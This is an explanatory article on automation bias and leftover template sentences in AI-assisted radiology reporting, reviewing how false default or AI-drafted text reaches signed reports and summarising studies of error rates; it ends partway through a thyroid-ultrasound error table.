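# Automation bias and propagated template errors in AI-assisted radiology reporting

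## How is a radiology report written, and where does automation enter?

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical imaging) describes what an X-ray, CT scan or other imaging examination shows and what it means for the patient. Part of the text now often comes from software, which can insert ready-made sentences from a template, complete phrases and, in some departments, use an AI model to write conclusions or whole reports. The radiologist edits this text and signs the report, taking responsibility for every sentence. A ready-made sentence that is false for this patient can stay in the report because nobody removed it. The radiologist can also give the software's suggestion more weight than the images support, which researchers call automation bias.

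Such mistakes matter because the report is a formal, medicolegally important document that commits the radiologist to an official interpretation, as Brady (2018) describes in *Radiology reporting*. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, in the vast majority of cases it is also the radiologist's only opportunity to tell the referring doctor anything.

### One chest CT, from request to signature

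In an invented but ordinary case, a doctor requests a chest CT for a 66-year-old former smoker with a cough and mentions a small lung nodule on last year's scan. The scanner produces several hundred cross-sectional images. The radiologist opens them on one set of screens, and the reporting program opens a text window for the same patient beside them.

The radiologist first reads the request, which contains the question the scan should answer, and then opens the earlier scan and its report, which show a 5 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. The radiologist then examines the new images organ by organ and dictates what they show: an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, previously 5 mm; no fluid around the lungs; and so on. This description forms the findings. Below it, the radiologist adds the impression, the short conclusion that the referring doctor acts on. In this example, the conclusion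 is that the nodule has grown, cancer is possible and the patient needs further tests. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* calls the impression the most critical component of the report. Finally, the radiologist reads the text through, corrects it and signs it.

Radiologists mostly dictate their reports to speech recognition software, which turns spoken words into text. They have used it since 1981, according to *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*. The earliest systems required a pause after every word, and programs for continuous speech followed in 1994. Speech recognition made reports available sooner, but limited data suggest that these reports contain more errors than those typed by people. If a program drops the word "no" from "no fluid", the sentence still reads fluently but has the opposite meaning. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through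 data mining* notes that finding such errors still depends solely on proofreading, so the final reading before signing was already important before AI models began writing report text.

### Templates and default normal text

Few radiologists want to dictate "no fluid around the lungs" thirty times a day. A template spares them the trouble: it is a prepared report text for one type of examination, with headings and often ready-made sentences. For a chest CT, part of one might read:

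> **Lungs:** No nodule, mass or consolidation.
> **Pleura:** No effusion.
> **Heart and mediastinum:** Heart size normal. No enlarged lymph nodes.
> **Upper abdomen:** Liver, gallbladder and adrenal glands normal.

These sentences are default normal text, which states that an organ is normal and stays in the report unless the radiologist changes it. In the example, the radiologist has to replace the line on the lungs and can leave the others if they are true. In *Position Statement on Structured Reporting*, which the Canadian Association of Radiologists approved in 2023, O'Sullivan, Kielar and colleagues recommend such templates for examinations that are often normal. One click brings up the normal report with most of the writing already done.

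Reporting software often inserts a template automatically. *Prepopulated Radiology Report Templates* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2012) describes these prepopulated templates, which the software usually selects by examination code. The sentence "No enlarged lymph nodes" may then be on the screen before the radiologist has looked at a single image.

Radiologists write out normal results mostly because referring doctors want them. Brady cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of hospital consultants thought "normal examination" a sufficient report, and a 2011 survey in which half of the referring clinicians suspected that a radiologist might not have looked at a feature that the report did not mention. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that a separate field for each organ works as a checklist, which helps a radiologist who is interrupted by a phone call halfway through a scan. This argument seems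 stronger for an empty field than for one that already contains "normal", since only the empty field shows that work remains. Concern about rote reporting of normal findings predates the software. Brady quotes a radiologist who in 1983 dismissed the recital of normal anatomy as a "mindless litany which is often truly lip service".

A retained template statement is a default sentence left in a report even though it contradicts what the radiologist found or dictated. Francis (2019), in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting*, gives the example of a report that says "no gallstones" for a patient whose gallbladder had already been surgically removed. In the chest CT, "No nodule" might remain a few lines from the description of the nodule.

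Templates are part of a wider practice called structured reporting, in which the radiologist reports under fixed headings, and in stricter forms with fixed answer options, instead of in free prose. Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021), in *Structured reporting in radiology*, describe two levels. Level 1 is a structured layout (templates and checklists), and level 2 is structured content (drop-down menus, pick lists, clickable decision trees). The Canadian statement defines three levels. Level 1 requires only standard parts such as history, findings and conclusion, level 2 adds a heading for each organ with free text beneath, and level 3 has data fields that accept terms from a fixed vocabulary. Because "level 2" can mean either menus or free text under headings, the terms "fixed headings" and "fixed answer options" are safer.

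Under a fixed heading, the radiologist can describe the nodule in any words, whereas with fixed options they enter its size in millimetres and choose between terms such as "solid" and "part-solid". A computer can search these answers, but the radiologist has to look at the menus to give them. Pinto dos Santos, Kotter and colleagues (2023) complain in *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*, an update from the European Society of Radiology, that most such software forces radiologists to look away from the images. Many dictation systems partly remedy this with spoken commands such as "next field".

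### Four newer functions

In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divide the path from the doctor's order to the patient's follow-up into nine stages and find that AI research concentrates on the later ones, especially image analysis and reporting. Within reporting, four functions now produce text that radiologists used to write.

**Autocompletion** expands a short command or the first words of a phrase into longer report text. In the older form, the radiologist says a keyword and the program pastes the paragraph stored under it. McLoud (2016), in *Proceedings of the International Cancer Imaging Society (ICIS) 16th Annual Teaching Course*, describes such "auto text" at Massachusetts General Hospital, used in addition to a standard normal report for every type of study. The newer form uses a language model, a program trained on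 large amounts of text to continue or rewrite it. The model suggests a likely continuation, which the radiologist accepts or ignores. In both forms, the radiologist is expected to check every detail the program added, including the side, the size and each negative finding. For example, if the program expands "nodule" to "stable nodule", it has added a claim that the nodule has not changed since an earlier scan.

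**Sorting dictation into a template** lets the radiologist dictate without following the headings. A language model receives the dictated prose and the template, and outputs a structured report. In effect, it has to split the prose into statements, assign each to a heading and reword it in the template's style. The radiologist should check that every statement appears under the right heading with its meaning intact, and that the model added nothing. Headings that the dictation did not cover need particular care. If the radiologist said nothing about the heart, the program can leave that heading empty or fill it with default normal text, and in the second case the report contains an observation that nobody made. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that GPT-4-class models do this conversion with high fidelity to the source, but on curated inputs.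 This shows that the conversion can work but does not establish that it is safe in clinical use.

**Writing the impression from the findings** starts one step later. The software takes the finished findings, sometimes with the reason for the examination, and drafts a conclusion. Commercial versions are trained on very large archives. Rad AI trained its model on over 500 million radiology reports, according to TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI*. In a comparison of 200 cancer CT reports by researchers at Rad AI and the Moffitt Cancer Center, that model's impressions averaged about 34 words, compared with about 41 for the radiologists' own and about 75 for those of general-purpose models. Rad AI has a commercial interest in the result. The radiologist has to check that the impression includes the findings that matter, ranks them sensibly and makes only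 recommendations that the findings support. Comparing the impression with the findings is not quite enough, because a model that works from text alone receives no images. If speech recognition turned 8 mm into 3 mm in the findings, the impression can repeat the wrong measurement and still match them.

**Drafting the whole report from the images** is the most demanding use of automation. A vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text, writes a complete report, including the findings. The radiologist reads the images, compares them with the draft, edits it and signs. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* likens this to the way a senior radiologist verifies and edits a trainee's report. The radiologist has to check every sentence against the images and also search them for anything the draft omits, which amounts to a full reading of the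 scan. Before that study, work on such drafts had covered only chest X-rays, which have one or two images each. A chest CT is a considerably harder case because it has several hundred.

"AI draft" covers any text, whether an impression or a report, that a model generates from images, dictated findings or earlier reports for a radiologist to edit and sign. These drafts arrive at different times. With sorting and impression drafting, the radiologist has looked at the images and put the findings into words before the model writes anything. A draft generated from the images can be ready when the radiologist opens the scan, like a prepopulated template. It probably matters that the template contains the same sentences for every patient, which an experienced radiologist knows by heart, while the draft is new each time and appears to be about this patient.

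### Automation bias, and a confusing term

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019), a joint statement of European and North American societies, defines automation bias as the tendency to favour machine-generated decisions while ignoring contrary data or conflicting human decisions. It lists fast reading as one condition that invites this bias. The idea comes from aviation research, which describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

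In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that illustrates the two forms. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They were told that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. The group with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84. These error rates come from students watching gauges and can't be applied to radiologists, but the experiment does show that an aid can improve overall performance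 and still cause errors that would not otherwise occur.

Drafted text blurs the line between errors of omission and errors of commission. If the draft of a chest CT report doesn't mention a nodule, and the radiologist therefore misses it, that is an error of omission. But a report tends to have a sentence for every organ, so a model that fails to detect the nodule may well write "Lungs: clear". A radiologist who accepts that false statement makes an error of commission, although the missed nodule is the same.

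The terms "commission error" and "omission error" cause confusion because some studies of radiology reports use them differently from research on automation bias. *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2014) defines a "commission error" as a statement retained from a standardised report that contradicts the dictated findings or impression. Its "omission errors" are also errors in the report text, identified by comparing the text with the audio recording. A radiologist who spots a nodule, measures it correctly and dictates it, but forgets to delete "No nodule", has made a commission error in this sense through an editing mistake, without over-relying on automation. A rate of "commission errors" from this line of work therefore measures contradictions in reports, not automation bias.

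### How common these tools are in 2026

Template use varies a great deal, and there is no single figure for it. The European society's 2023 update found that structured reporting was still not widespread in clinical routine. Colleagues asked informally for the update said that most reports in Sweden were free dictation, that using templates in the United Kingdom was mostly a personal choice, and that individual departments in the United States used a variety of them, mainly for cross-sectional imaging. Francis, from the University of Michigan, had described structured reporting as widely used in most American academic practices by 2019. Cincinnati Children's Hospital, where Hawkins worked, used structured reports for more than 95% of examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*.

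The best data on AI use come from the United Kingdom, where 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024, according to the workforce data behind the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In 2025, 58% of departments used AI to identify features of interest on scans, but only 11% used it to draft reports. Only 24% of the departments that drafted reports with AI reported a lower workload, though this was the largest share for any use of AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. The survey counts departments, so a department where one person drafts reports with AI counts as much as one where everyone does.

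For the United States the evidence is more anecdotal. TechTarget quotes a radiologist who has used Rad AI for five years at Radiology Associates of North Texas, a group of more than 300 radiologists, so impression drafting, at least, is not new there. Official figures may also miss some use. *4 in 5 RSNA Radiologists Say Their Organizations Quietly Use "Shadow AI"*, a press release from the market-research firm Black Book Research, reports a poll in which 63% of respondents said that tools without formal approval, including general chatbots, turned up most often in report drafting or help with impressions. The percentage deserves little trust given its source, but if the pattern is roughly right, some of the AI text in signed reports comes from programs that no department chose or tested.

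## How does an error in a template or draft reach the signed report?

A false sentence in a template or draft reaches the signed report when the radiologist leaves it in place while editing and then overlooks it in the final read-through. A leftover default sentence often contradicts something else in the report, so careful proofreading can find it. If the false sentence agrees with the rest of the text, the radiologist can find it only by going back to the images.

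### Default text that nobody removed

In the oldest route, which involves no AI or software fault, the radiologist leaves an untrue default line from the template in the report. If the radiologist dictates the abnormality but forgets to delete the default, the report contradicts itself. If the radiologist never looks at the organ that line describes, the report is consistent and reads as though someone had checked.

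A radiologist describes a case in Diagnostic Imaging's *Why Radiologists Should Review Reports Carefully* (2011). An ultrasound had shown several liver lesions that might have been metastases (cancer that has spread from another organ), and the radiologist who read it correctly recommended an MRI. The same report described a normal gallbladder, although surgeons had removed the patient's gallbladder ten years earlier. The sentence was a "canned" line that the radiologist had overlooked.

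The radiologist who wrote the article read the MRI a few days later, noted the expected signs of the gallbladder operation and compared the liver with the ultrasound. This was a second chance to catch the mistake, but the radiologist had read only the part of the ultrasound report about the lesions. The patient caught the mistake when she read her reports online. She rang her doctor's office, frantic, because she thought the ultrasound must belong to somebody else.

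The lesions were benign, and the author asked the first radiologist to amend the report. The false sentence does not seem to have changed the patient's treatment, but it made her doubt the rest of the report, which was correct. The second radiologist had written the contrary finding in the MRI report but didn't spot the contradiction, because the two statements were in separate documents.

### Wrong templates and faulty templates

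Sometimes the whole template is wrong for the examination. The template is usually chosen by examination code, so a booking error or a late change of plan brings up text for an examination that didn't happen. Suppose a doctor orders a CT with contrast dye, but the staff leave out the dye because the patient has poor kidney function. The template may still contain "No abnormal enhancement", although nobody could have judged how the tissue takes up dye without giving it.

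A language model can also choose the template by reading the report text. Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* with an open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The model picked from 150 templates for 914 archived German reports. For 74.4% of the reports, it chose exactly the template or set of templates that radiologists had marked as best. The figure was 83.0% for reports on a single body region but only 29.7% for reports covering several. Some of the misses were mild, since the model had picked a related template from the right family. A typical example of a more serious mistake was filing an X-ray of an arm or leg after surgery under the pelvis template.

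In that system, choosing the wrong template does limited harm because the model has to write "not mentioned" wherever the source report has no information. If the template were prefilled with normal findings, the same mistake could produce a knee report that describes a normal pelvis.

Even the right template for an examination can contain a false sentence. If a department shortens its lung scan to end above the adrenal glands (small hormone-producing glands on top of the kidneys) but leaves the adrenal line in the template, every later report of this type can describe organs that aren't on the images.

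A forgotten line, as in the gallbladder case, affects one patient, and the same radiologist may well get the next report right. An error in the template itself repeats across patients and radiologists until someone corrects the template. A radiologist who notices the bad line may delete it only from the report at hand, so the next patient's report starts with the same line. One edit to the template can stop the error in new reports, but it doesn't correct those that radiologists have already signed.

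One template can reach many reports. When Puttkammer and colleagues ran their system on the whole archive of a Munich university hospital, a single chest X-ray template accounted for 493,844 structured reports from sixteen years. Their templates contain instructions rather than ready-made normal sentences, so this figure is only an indication of the possible scale. They also build specialised templates on top of general ones, for example a CT template for suspected lung clots on top of the general chest CT template. A change to the general template reaches all the templates built on it, except where a specialised template has its own version of the section. This saves a lot of maintenance, but a mistake in the general template would spread in the same way.

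A default can do harm even before anyone signs. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical institutions, teaches this with a mammogram case that it states is fictitious, though meant to illustrate common problems:

1. A radiologist reads a 45-year-old woman's screening mammogram, finds something abnormal and starts a report that recommends further tests.
2. The record system sets every new report to "normal", and the radiologist has to change this by hand.
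3. The radiologist is slow to finish, and a safeguard in the system closes the report and stores it as a draft, still with the "normal" setting.
4. The system automatically sends the woman and her doctor a letter with a normal result.
5. Eighteen months later she notices a lump, and further tests show stage II breast cancer.

In the story, the woman sues and the case settles. CRICO concludes that the system should have alerted the radiologist to the unsigned report and should never have sent out an unfinished result. The mechanism is plausible, though an invented case can't show how often it happens. Better proofreading would not have prevented the error, because the radiologist had recognised the abnormality and put the right recommendation into the draft, and the letter went out before the final reading. The setting that caused this applied to every mammogram in the system.

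### Phrases and sentences that a program adds

With autocompletion, the false text appears while the radiologist is writing. Suppose a radiologist who wants to report fluid around the left lung types "small pleural", and the program offers "small right pleural effusion". The suggestion is fluent and close to what the radiologist meant, and accepting it may take one keystroke. If the program uses only the preceding text, it has no information about which side the fluid is on.

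A sentence with the wrong side or size still reads fluently, as does one from which speech recognition has dropped a "no". Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, points out that a report placing a collapsed lung on the wrong side can misdirect a procedure to the healthy side of the chest. A missing "no" can lead to needless treatment, and an added one can falsely reassure the doctor and delay follow-up.

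Some indirect evidence suggests that these words cause trouble in ordinary reporting. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* tracked the changes made to 78,625 reports that residents (doctors training as radiologists) had drafted at University Hospital Basel. The four words that changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". If the reports were in German, as seems likely, the last two are probably *ein* and *kein*, which differ by a single letter. The study did not examine autocompletion, so it doesn't show whether a program that suggests phrases would make these errors more or less common. It also counted errors that proofreading had caught, a check that a senior radiologist who signs without a second reader does not have.

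Puttkammer and colleagues provide the most useful error rates for models that sort a radiologist's words into a template. Five residents compared 920 structured reports with the original text, field by field, and found unsupported content in 5 of 513 radiography reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%).

Those rates are low, but the residents corrected only reports for which they had judged the template appropriate, so the rates exclude cases where the wrong template was chosen. The model also started from finished, archived reports, which presumably lack the hesitations and corrections of live dictation. Other errors were more common than invented content. The residents changed 11.3% of all fields, and when a senior radiologist reviewed the 50 worst reports of each type, the main error was incomplete transcription in 63 of the 100, wrong or misplaced text in 29 and invention in only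 4.

Puttkammer and colleagues regard omissions as the more manageable failure because a missing statement leaves a visibly empty field, but a partial omission does not. If the radiologist dictated "8 mm nodule, previously 5 mm" and the model kept only "8 mm nodule", the field looks complete but leaves out the growth, which is the most important part. Default normal text would make even a complete omission hard to see, because a normal sentence would fill the field.

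### From the findings to the impression, and to the next scan

One invented example can follow a single false sentence from the findings into a generated impression and then into the following year.

The former smoker in the first section has a growing lung nodule, but the lowest images of his or her chest CT also show a 20 mm lump in the left adrenal gland. The lump is harmless and has been there for years. The radiologist concentrates on the lung, rewrites the template's lung line and leaves "Liver, gallbladder and adrenal glands normal" as it is, so the findings now contain one false sentence.

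The software sends the findings to the impression model, which drafts an impression that the nodule has grown and may be cancer, and adds "No sign of spread to the upper abdomen." This is a reasonable summary of the text, but it carries more weight than the default line did because it seems to address whether a possible lung cancer has spread. A doctor who reads it will assume that someone considered this. The radiologist compares the impression with the findings, sees that they agree, and signs.

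Surgeons remove the nodule, which proves to be an early cancer. A year later, another radiologist reads the follow-up CT, notices the lump in the adrenal gland and opens last year's report, which lists the adrenal glands as normal. The radiologist therefore reports a "new 20 mm left adrenal mass, suspicious for metastasis". The patient, who may well be cured, now faces more scans and perhaps a biopsy. Checking last year's images would have quickly shown that the lump was already there and has not grown.

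After the forgotten line, every step in this chain was a reasonable use of the available text. The sentence also looked more trustworthy at each step, first as a default, then as part of a conclusion, and finally as last year's signed result.

Alzughaibi tested how well the quality of an impression predicts the quality of the findings it is based on. The model RadVLM wrote findings for 3,000 public chest X-rays, then wrote impressions from those findings. Alzughaibi scored the findings by how well their clinical facts and the links between those facts matched the radiologist's report. The impressions were scored by how close their meaning was to the radiologist's impression. The findings averaged 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but flaws in the scoring program keep even a faithful report well below 1.

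The two scores were only weakly related. Alzughaibi's figures imply that when the model's impression was one standard deviation closer to the radiologist's, its findings scored only about 0.03 better. The model's impressions were also easier to read than the radiologists'. The study tested one model from early 2025 on one collection of images, so the numbers may not hold for newer systems. Still, they fit the example above, in which nothing about the impression would have made the radiologist doubt the findings.

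*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, a study of commercial impression software by Rad AI and the Moffitt Cancer Center, doesn't give an error rate, but it does report clinicians' scores for impressions from 200 cancer CT reports. The radiologists who had written the original reports gave Rad AI's model an average of 2.88 out of 3 for correctness and their own impressions 2.85. The smallest possible deduction was one point, so at most about 12% of the model's impressions and 15% of the radiologists' own lost any points for correctness. The radiologists rated the model's impressions slightly less complete than their own (2.74 against 2.87), and all groups of raters thought harm unlikely.

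These scores suggest that the raters thought the impressions were about as good as the radiologists'. But when independent radiologists scored the same impressions for correctness, their agreement was only 0.03, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because such measures tend to be low when nearly everyone gives top marks. Even so, it's hard to derive an error rate from judgements on which experts agree so little.

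Radiologists have long known about the problem in the last step of the example, relying on last year's report. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* lists three names for excessive trust in an earlier report: prior report bias, alliterative error and satisfaction of report. *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory* cites a study by Kim and Mansfield in which satisfaction of report accounted for 6% of radiology errors. Failure to consult earlier examinations accounted for another 5%, so radiologists can't solve the problem by ignoring them. These percentages are shares of known errors, not of all reports, and they concern what the radiologist believed, whether or not any text was copied.

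Copying from old reports makes it easier for an error to persist. For a follow-up scan, a radiologist may paste in last year's report and edit only the findings that have changed, so any error in the remaining text stays in the new report. Copied text is probably more persuasive than a template, because it describes this patient and a colleague has signed it. If the second radiologist in the example had overlooked the lump and pasted in the old adrenal line, two signed reports would have described the glands as normal, and a third reader would have had even less reason to check them.

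Radiologists can miss slow growth when they repeat "unchanged" from year to year, even if each comparison with the previous scan is nearly accurate. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a 71-year-old man who had regular scans after surgery for colon cancer. The radiologist compared a small lung nodule only with the most recent previous scan and reported no change. The full series showed that the nodule had been growing slowly, and it turned out to be a metastasis.

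An AI result can look like independent confirmation of an earlier report. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives an example from breast imaging. An earlier ultrasound report mentions a suspicious lesion in the left breast, and an AI system marks the same place on the new mammogram. The radiologist sees it too, stops searching and misses a cluster of suspicious calcium specks in the other breast. Ending the search after finding something is arguably a different error, but the example shows that an earlier report and an AI result can both be correct and still leave something out. When a model uses earlier reports to write a draft, agreement between them may mean even less, because the draft can repeat the old report.

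### Drafts written from the images

A draft written from the images can be wrong from the start. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, the researchers trained the model on X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals and meant it to give a preliminary reading before the radiologist saw the image.

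Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) tabulate the results in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. Readers found false positives (abnormalities that weren't there) in 971 of 8,580 ratings of the AI reports (11.3%), compared with 9.7% for radiologists' reports. They found false negatives (missed abnormalities) in 18.5% of ratings of the AI reports, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports. Elsewhere, the review gives the AI reports' false-positive count as 1,527, which doesn't match the percentage and is actually the radiologists' false-negative count. The 8,580 are repeated ratings rather than separate patients, so they provide less evidence than the number suggests. On these figures, the AI drafts were slightly worse than radiologists' reports, and both contained many errors.

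The choice of model makes a very large difference. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, gave five specialised models one frontal chest X-ray from each of 478 emergency patients in Seoul, without earlier images or clinical information. Three chest radiologists rated the unedited drafts and the original radiologists' reports, without knowing which was which.

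| Who or what wrote the report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Invented content | Language rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead did better than the radiologists on misses, but its maker, Soombit.ai, is among the study's affiliations, so an independent test would be welcome. The radiologists may also have been fairly easy to beat, since half of their reports were five words or fewer and residents wrote many of them. The last column is the most worrying for anyone editing a draft, because Lingshu had the highest rate of serious misses, yet the raters judged its language clear more often than the radiologists'.

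Lim and colleagues counted as "invented content" only information that nobody could obtain from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, the patient's history or a side view. One draft recorded a conversation with another doctor that had never taken place. If a model described a collapsed lung that wasn't there, they counted this as a misreading. The 17.4% for MAIRA-2 therefore can't be compared with the 1.0% for sorted radiography reports, where the residents flagged any content that the source text didn't support.

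These are error rates before editing, and a radiologist who corrects the draft can remove many of the errors. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, for instance, radiologists' ratings of accuracy did not change when drafts were used in 11,980 live readings.

Like an error in a template, a model's recurring error can affect many patients' reports. If a model tends to invent comparisons, probably because so many of the reports in its training data contain them, it will do so in every hospital that uses it. A faulty template repeats the same sentence, which someone may eventually recognise and anyone with access can delete. But a model words its invented comparisons differently each time, so each one can look like an isolated slip to the radiologist who corrects it, and a department may need to collect many corrections before anyone sees the pattern.

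## How often do template errors reach signed reports?

The most direct measurement comes from one American children's hospital, where leftover template sentences contradicted the radiologist's dictation in about 4% of reports before the hospital redesigned its templates and about 1% afterwards. Both figures are more than ten years old, and neither includes false template sentences that didn't contradict anything the radiologist dictated. Newer audits cover far more reports but don't separate template errors from other errors.

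In 2011, the radiologist who described the "canned" gallbladder sentence in Diagnostic Imaging complained of a "paucity of literature" on how often prefilled text causes errors. Researchers at Cincinnati Children's Hospital published two studies of the question over the next three years.

### The Cincinnati studies

Hawkins and colleagues (2012) studied the automatic insertion of templates, which they expected to shorten dictation and reduce errors. They included all examinations that radiologists dictated with the department's speech recognition system over two consecutive weeks. In only one of those weeks, the system put a standard report into the text window before the radiologist began. The researchers checked reports against the audio recordings to distinguish what a radiologist had said from what ended up in the text.

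Neither expectation held up. As Nobel and colleagues summarise the result, prepopulation alone affected neither the error rate nor the dictation time.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The study covered 311 reports, according to AuntMinnie. If about half came from each week, a difference in error rates of less than roughly ten percentage points could easily have looked like chance variation. The researchers also recorded how often radiologists used the standard report, so radiologists could presumably still insert it manually in the week without automatic insertion. If so, the study compared two ways of inserting a template, and we can infer little from it about reports written without one.

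The hospital meanwhile rewrote its templates for the whole department. Many people worked on them for 18 months, and they kept only the positive and negative statements that a diagnosis requires. Hawkins and colleagues then had two radiologists check 644 of the new reports against the audio, and in 2014 they published a comparison with the 311 earlier ones. The approximate counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

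| Reports with at least one | Earlier reports (311) | After the redesign (644) |
|---|---|---|
| Retained template statement | 3.9% (about 12) | 0.8% (about 5) |
| Omission that changed the meaning | 3.5% (about 11) | 1.2% (about 8) |
| Error other than grammar | 33% (about 103) | 26% (about 167) |

The fall from 12 in 311 to 5 in 644 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007), but the counts are small, so both rates are uncertain. The later rate of 0.8% is based on only five reports with template errors, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 2%. The interval for the earlier rate is about 2% to 7%.

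Even the lower rate would produce many errors in a large department. Stanford Health Care's online summary of its template programme lists 228 templates, which covered 199,000 of the department's 212,000 examinations. At 0.8%, about 1,600 of those reports would contain a leftover sentence that contradicts the dictation. The rate could be higher in hospitals for adults, who have probably had more organs removed than children, but the Cincinnati researchers did not test this.

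The two radiologists still found some kind of error in 37% of the new reports, about half of them in grammar or minor punctuation. AuntMinnie also reports that nonsense errors rose from 0.05 to 0.4 per report. That would be an eightfold increase, to more than 250 nonsense errors in 644 reports. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in errors other than grammar, so the 0.4 figure may be a misprint.

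### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

In Hawkins and colleagues' study, the same two radiologists judged both sets of reports and the department used the same version of the speech recognition software throughout, so neither a change of reviewers nor a software update explains the improvement. But anything else that changed between the two samples could also have lowered the error rate, such as the mix of examinations, the staff or their experience with the software. The reviewers could probably tell which reports used the new templates, since these had a different layout.

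During the template programme, the department audited reports every quarter to see whether radiologists kept to the standard format. Radiologists may well proofread more carefully when they know that someone will look at their reports. A Mayo Clinic study gives this some support. *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, 2015) reports that the error rate fell over 40 months of regular audits, while a new dictation microphone made no significant difference, and suggests that regular feedback may reduce errors. Radiologists in the Cincinnati study had not received their individual results, so feedback of that kind can't explain the change there, but the quarterly audits might explain part of it.

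Sources disagree about the comparison group in the study by Hawkins and colleagues. Nobel and colleagues list it as free text, whereas AuntMinnie says the earlier reports used standard templates that still required radiologists to dictate the content. AuntMinnie's account fits the results better, because a report written without a template can't retain a template statement. The study therefore supports carefully written templates over the department's earlier ones. It doesn't show that templates produce fewer errors than free dictation, which can't produce retained template statements.

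A randomised comparison would have been more conclusive. For instance, the hospital could have given the new templates to a randomly chosen half of its radiologists first and audited both halves over the same months.

### What proofreaders changed in Basel

At University Hospital Basel, some subspecialties used templates while others wrote prose, so the two can be compared over the same period. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* counted the words that senior radiologists added or deleted in proofreading 78,625 reports by residents between September 2017 and December 2018. The average report had 131 words, of which the seniors changed 4.1. They changed more in CT and MRI reports (6.4 and 6.7 words) than in X-ray reports, where they changed a word in about one report in four or five.

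Body and chest radiologists used structured templates for every examination, and many of the templates were prefilled with normal findings. In the findings section of these reports, proofreaders changed an average of 0.2 words, compared with 2.0 words in the subspecialties that wrote prose. The impressions, which everyone dictated freely, showed no such gap. This pattern suggests that the templates contributed to the difference, because if body and chest residents were just better writers, their impressions should have needed fewer corrections too.

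Much of the tenfold difference comes from neuroradiology, which contributed 23% of all reports but 71% of the changes to findings. Without it, the remaining prose subspecialties averaged about 0.8 changed words per report, calculated from the study's counts, and the advantage of structured reporting shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. Neuroradiologists may have edited more because their cases were harder or because they are fussier about wording.

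A more serious problem is that changed words are an unreliable measure of errors. The count includes text that proofreaders moved and missing content that they added. It also leaves out errors they missed. If a senior radiologist skims past "Adrenal glands normal" when it is false, the report counts as needing no correction. If proofreaders read familiar default sentences less carefully than a resident's own prose, templates would reduce the number of changes even if they did nothing for accuracy. The Basel data can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

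Structured reporting did not affect how often proofreaders changed "right", "left", "one" and "none". They changed each word about once in every 9 to 14 reports. The reports were in German, in which speech recognition can easily confuse *eine* ("one") with *keine* ("none"). Templates may spare residents much of the dictation, but residents still have to enter the side of an abnormality and can get it wrong.

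The study also leaves out reports that senior radiologists dictated and signed at once, because no earlier version existed for comparison. The comparison tool could track only 55% of the 142,888 reports the department produced in the period. The untracked reports may matter more to the question of what reaches the patient's record, since nobody else proofread them.

### When software fills in the conclusion

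Some templates generate text from the radiologist's answers. Diagnostic Imaging's *Structured and Automated Reporting Can Eliminate Thyroid Ultrasound Errors* (2020) describes a test of such a template at Duke University with TI-RADS, a scoring system for thyroid nodules. The radiologist assigns points for features such as the nodule's shape and edge and adds them up. The total determines a risk category, and the category and the nodule's size determine the recommendation, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

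Four radiologists each dictated 20 ultrasound examinations with each of four templates, so each template produced 80 reports. The most advanced template had software that added the points, accounted for the nodule's size and inserted the recommendation.

| Type of error | Free text | Minimal structure | Full structure | Full structure with automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points assigned | 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
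| Addition | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk category | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommendation | 17 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
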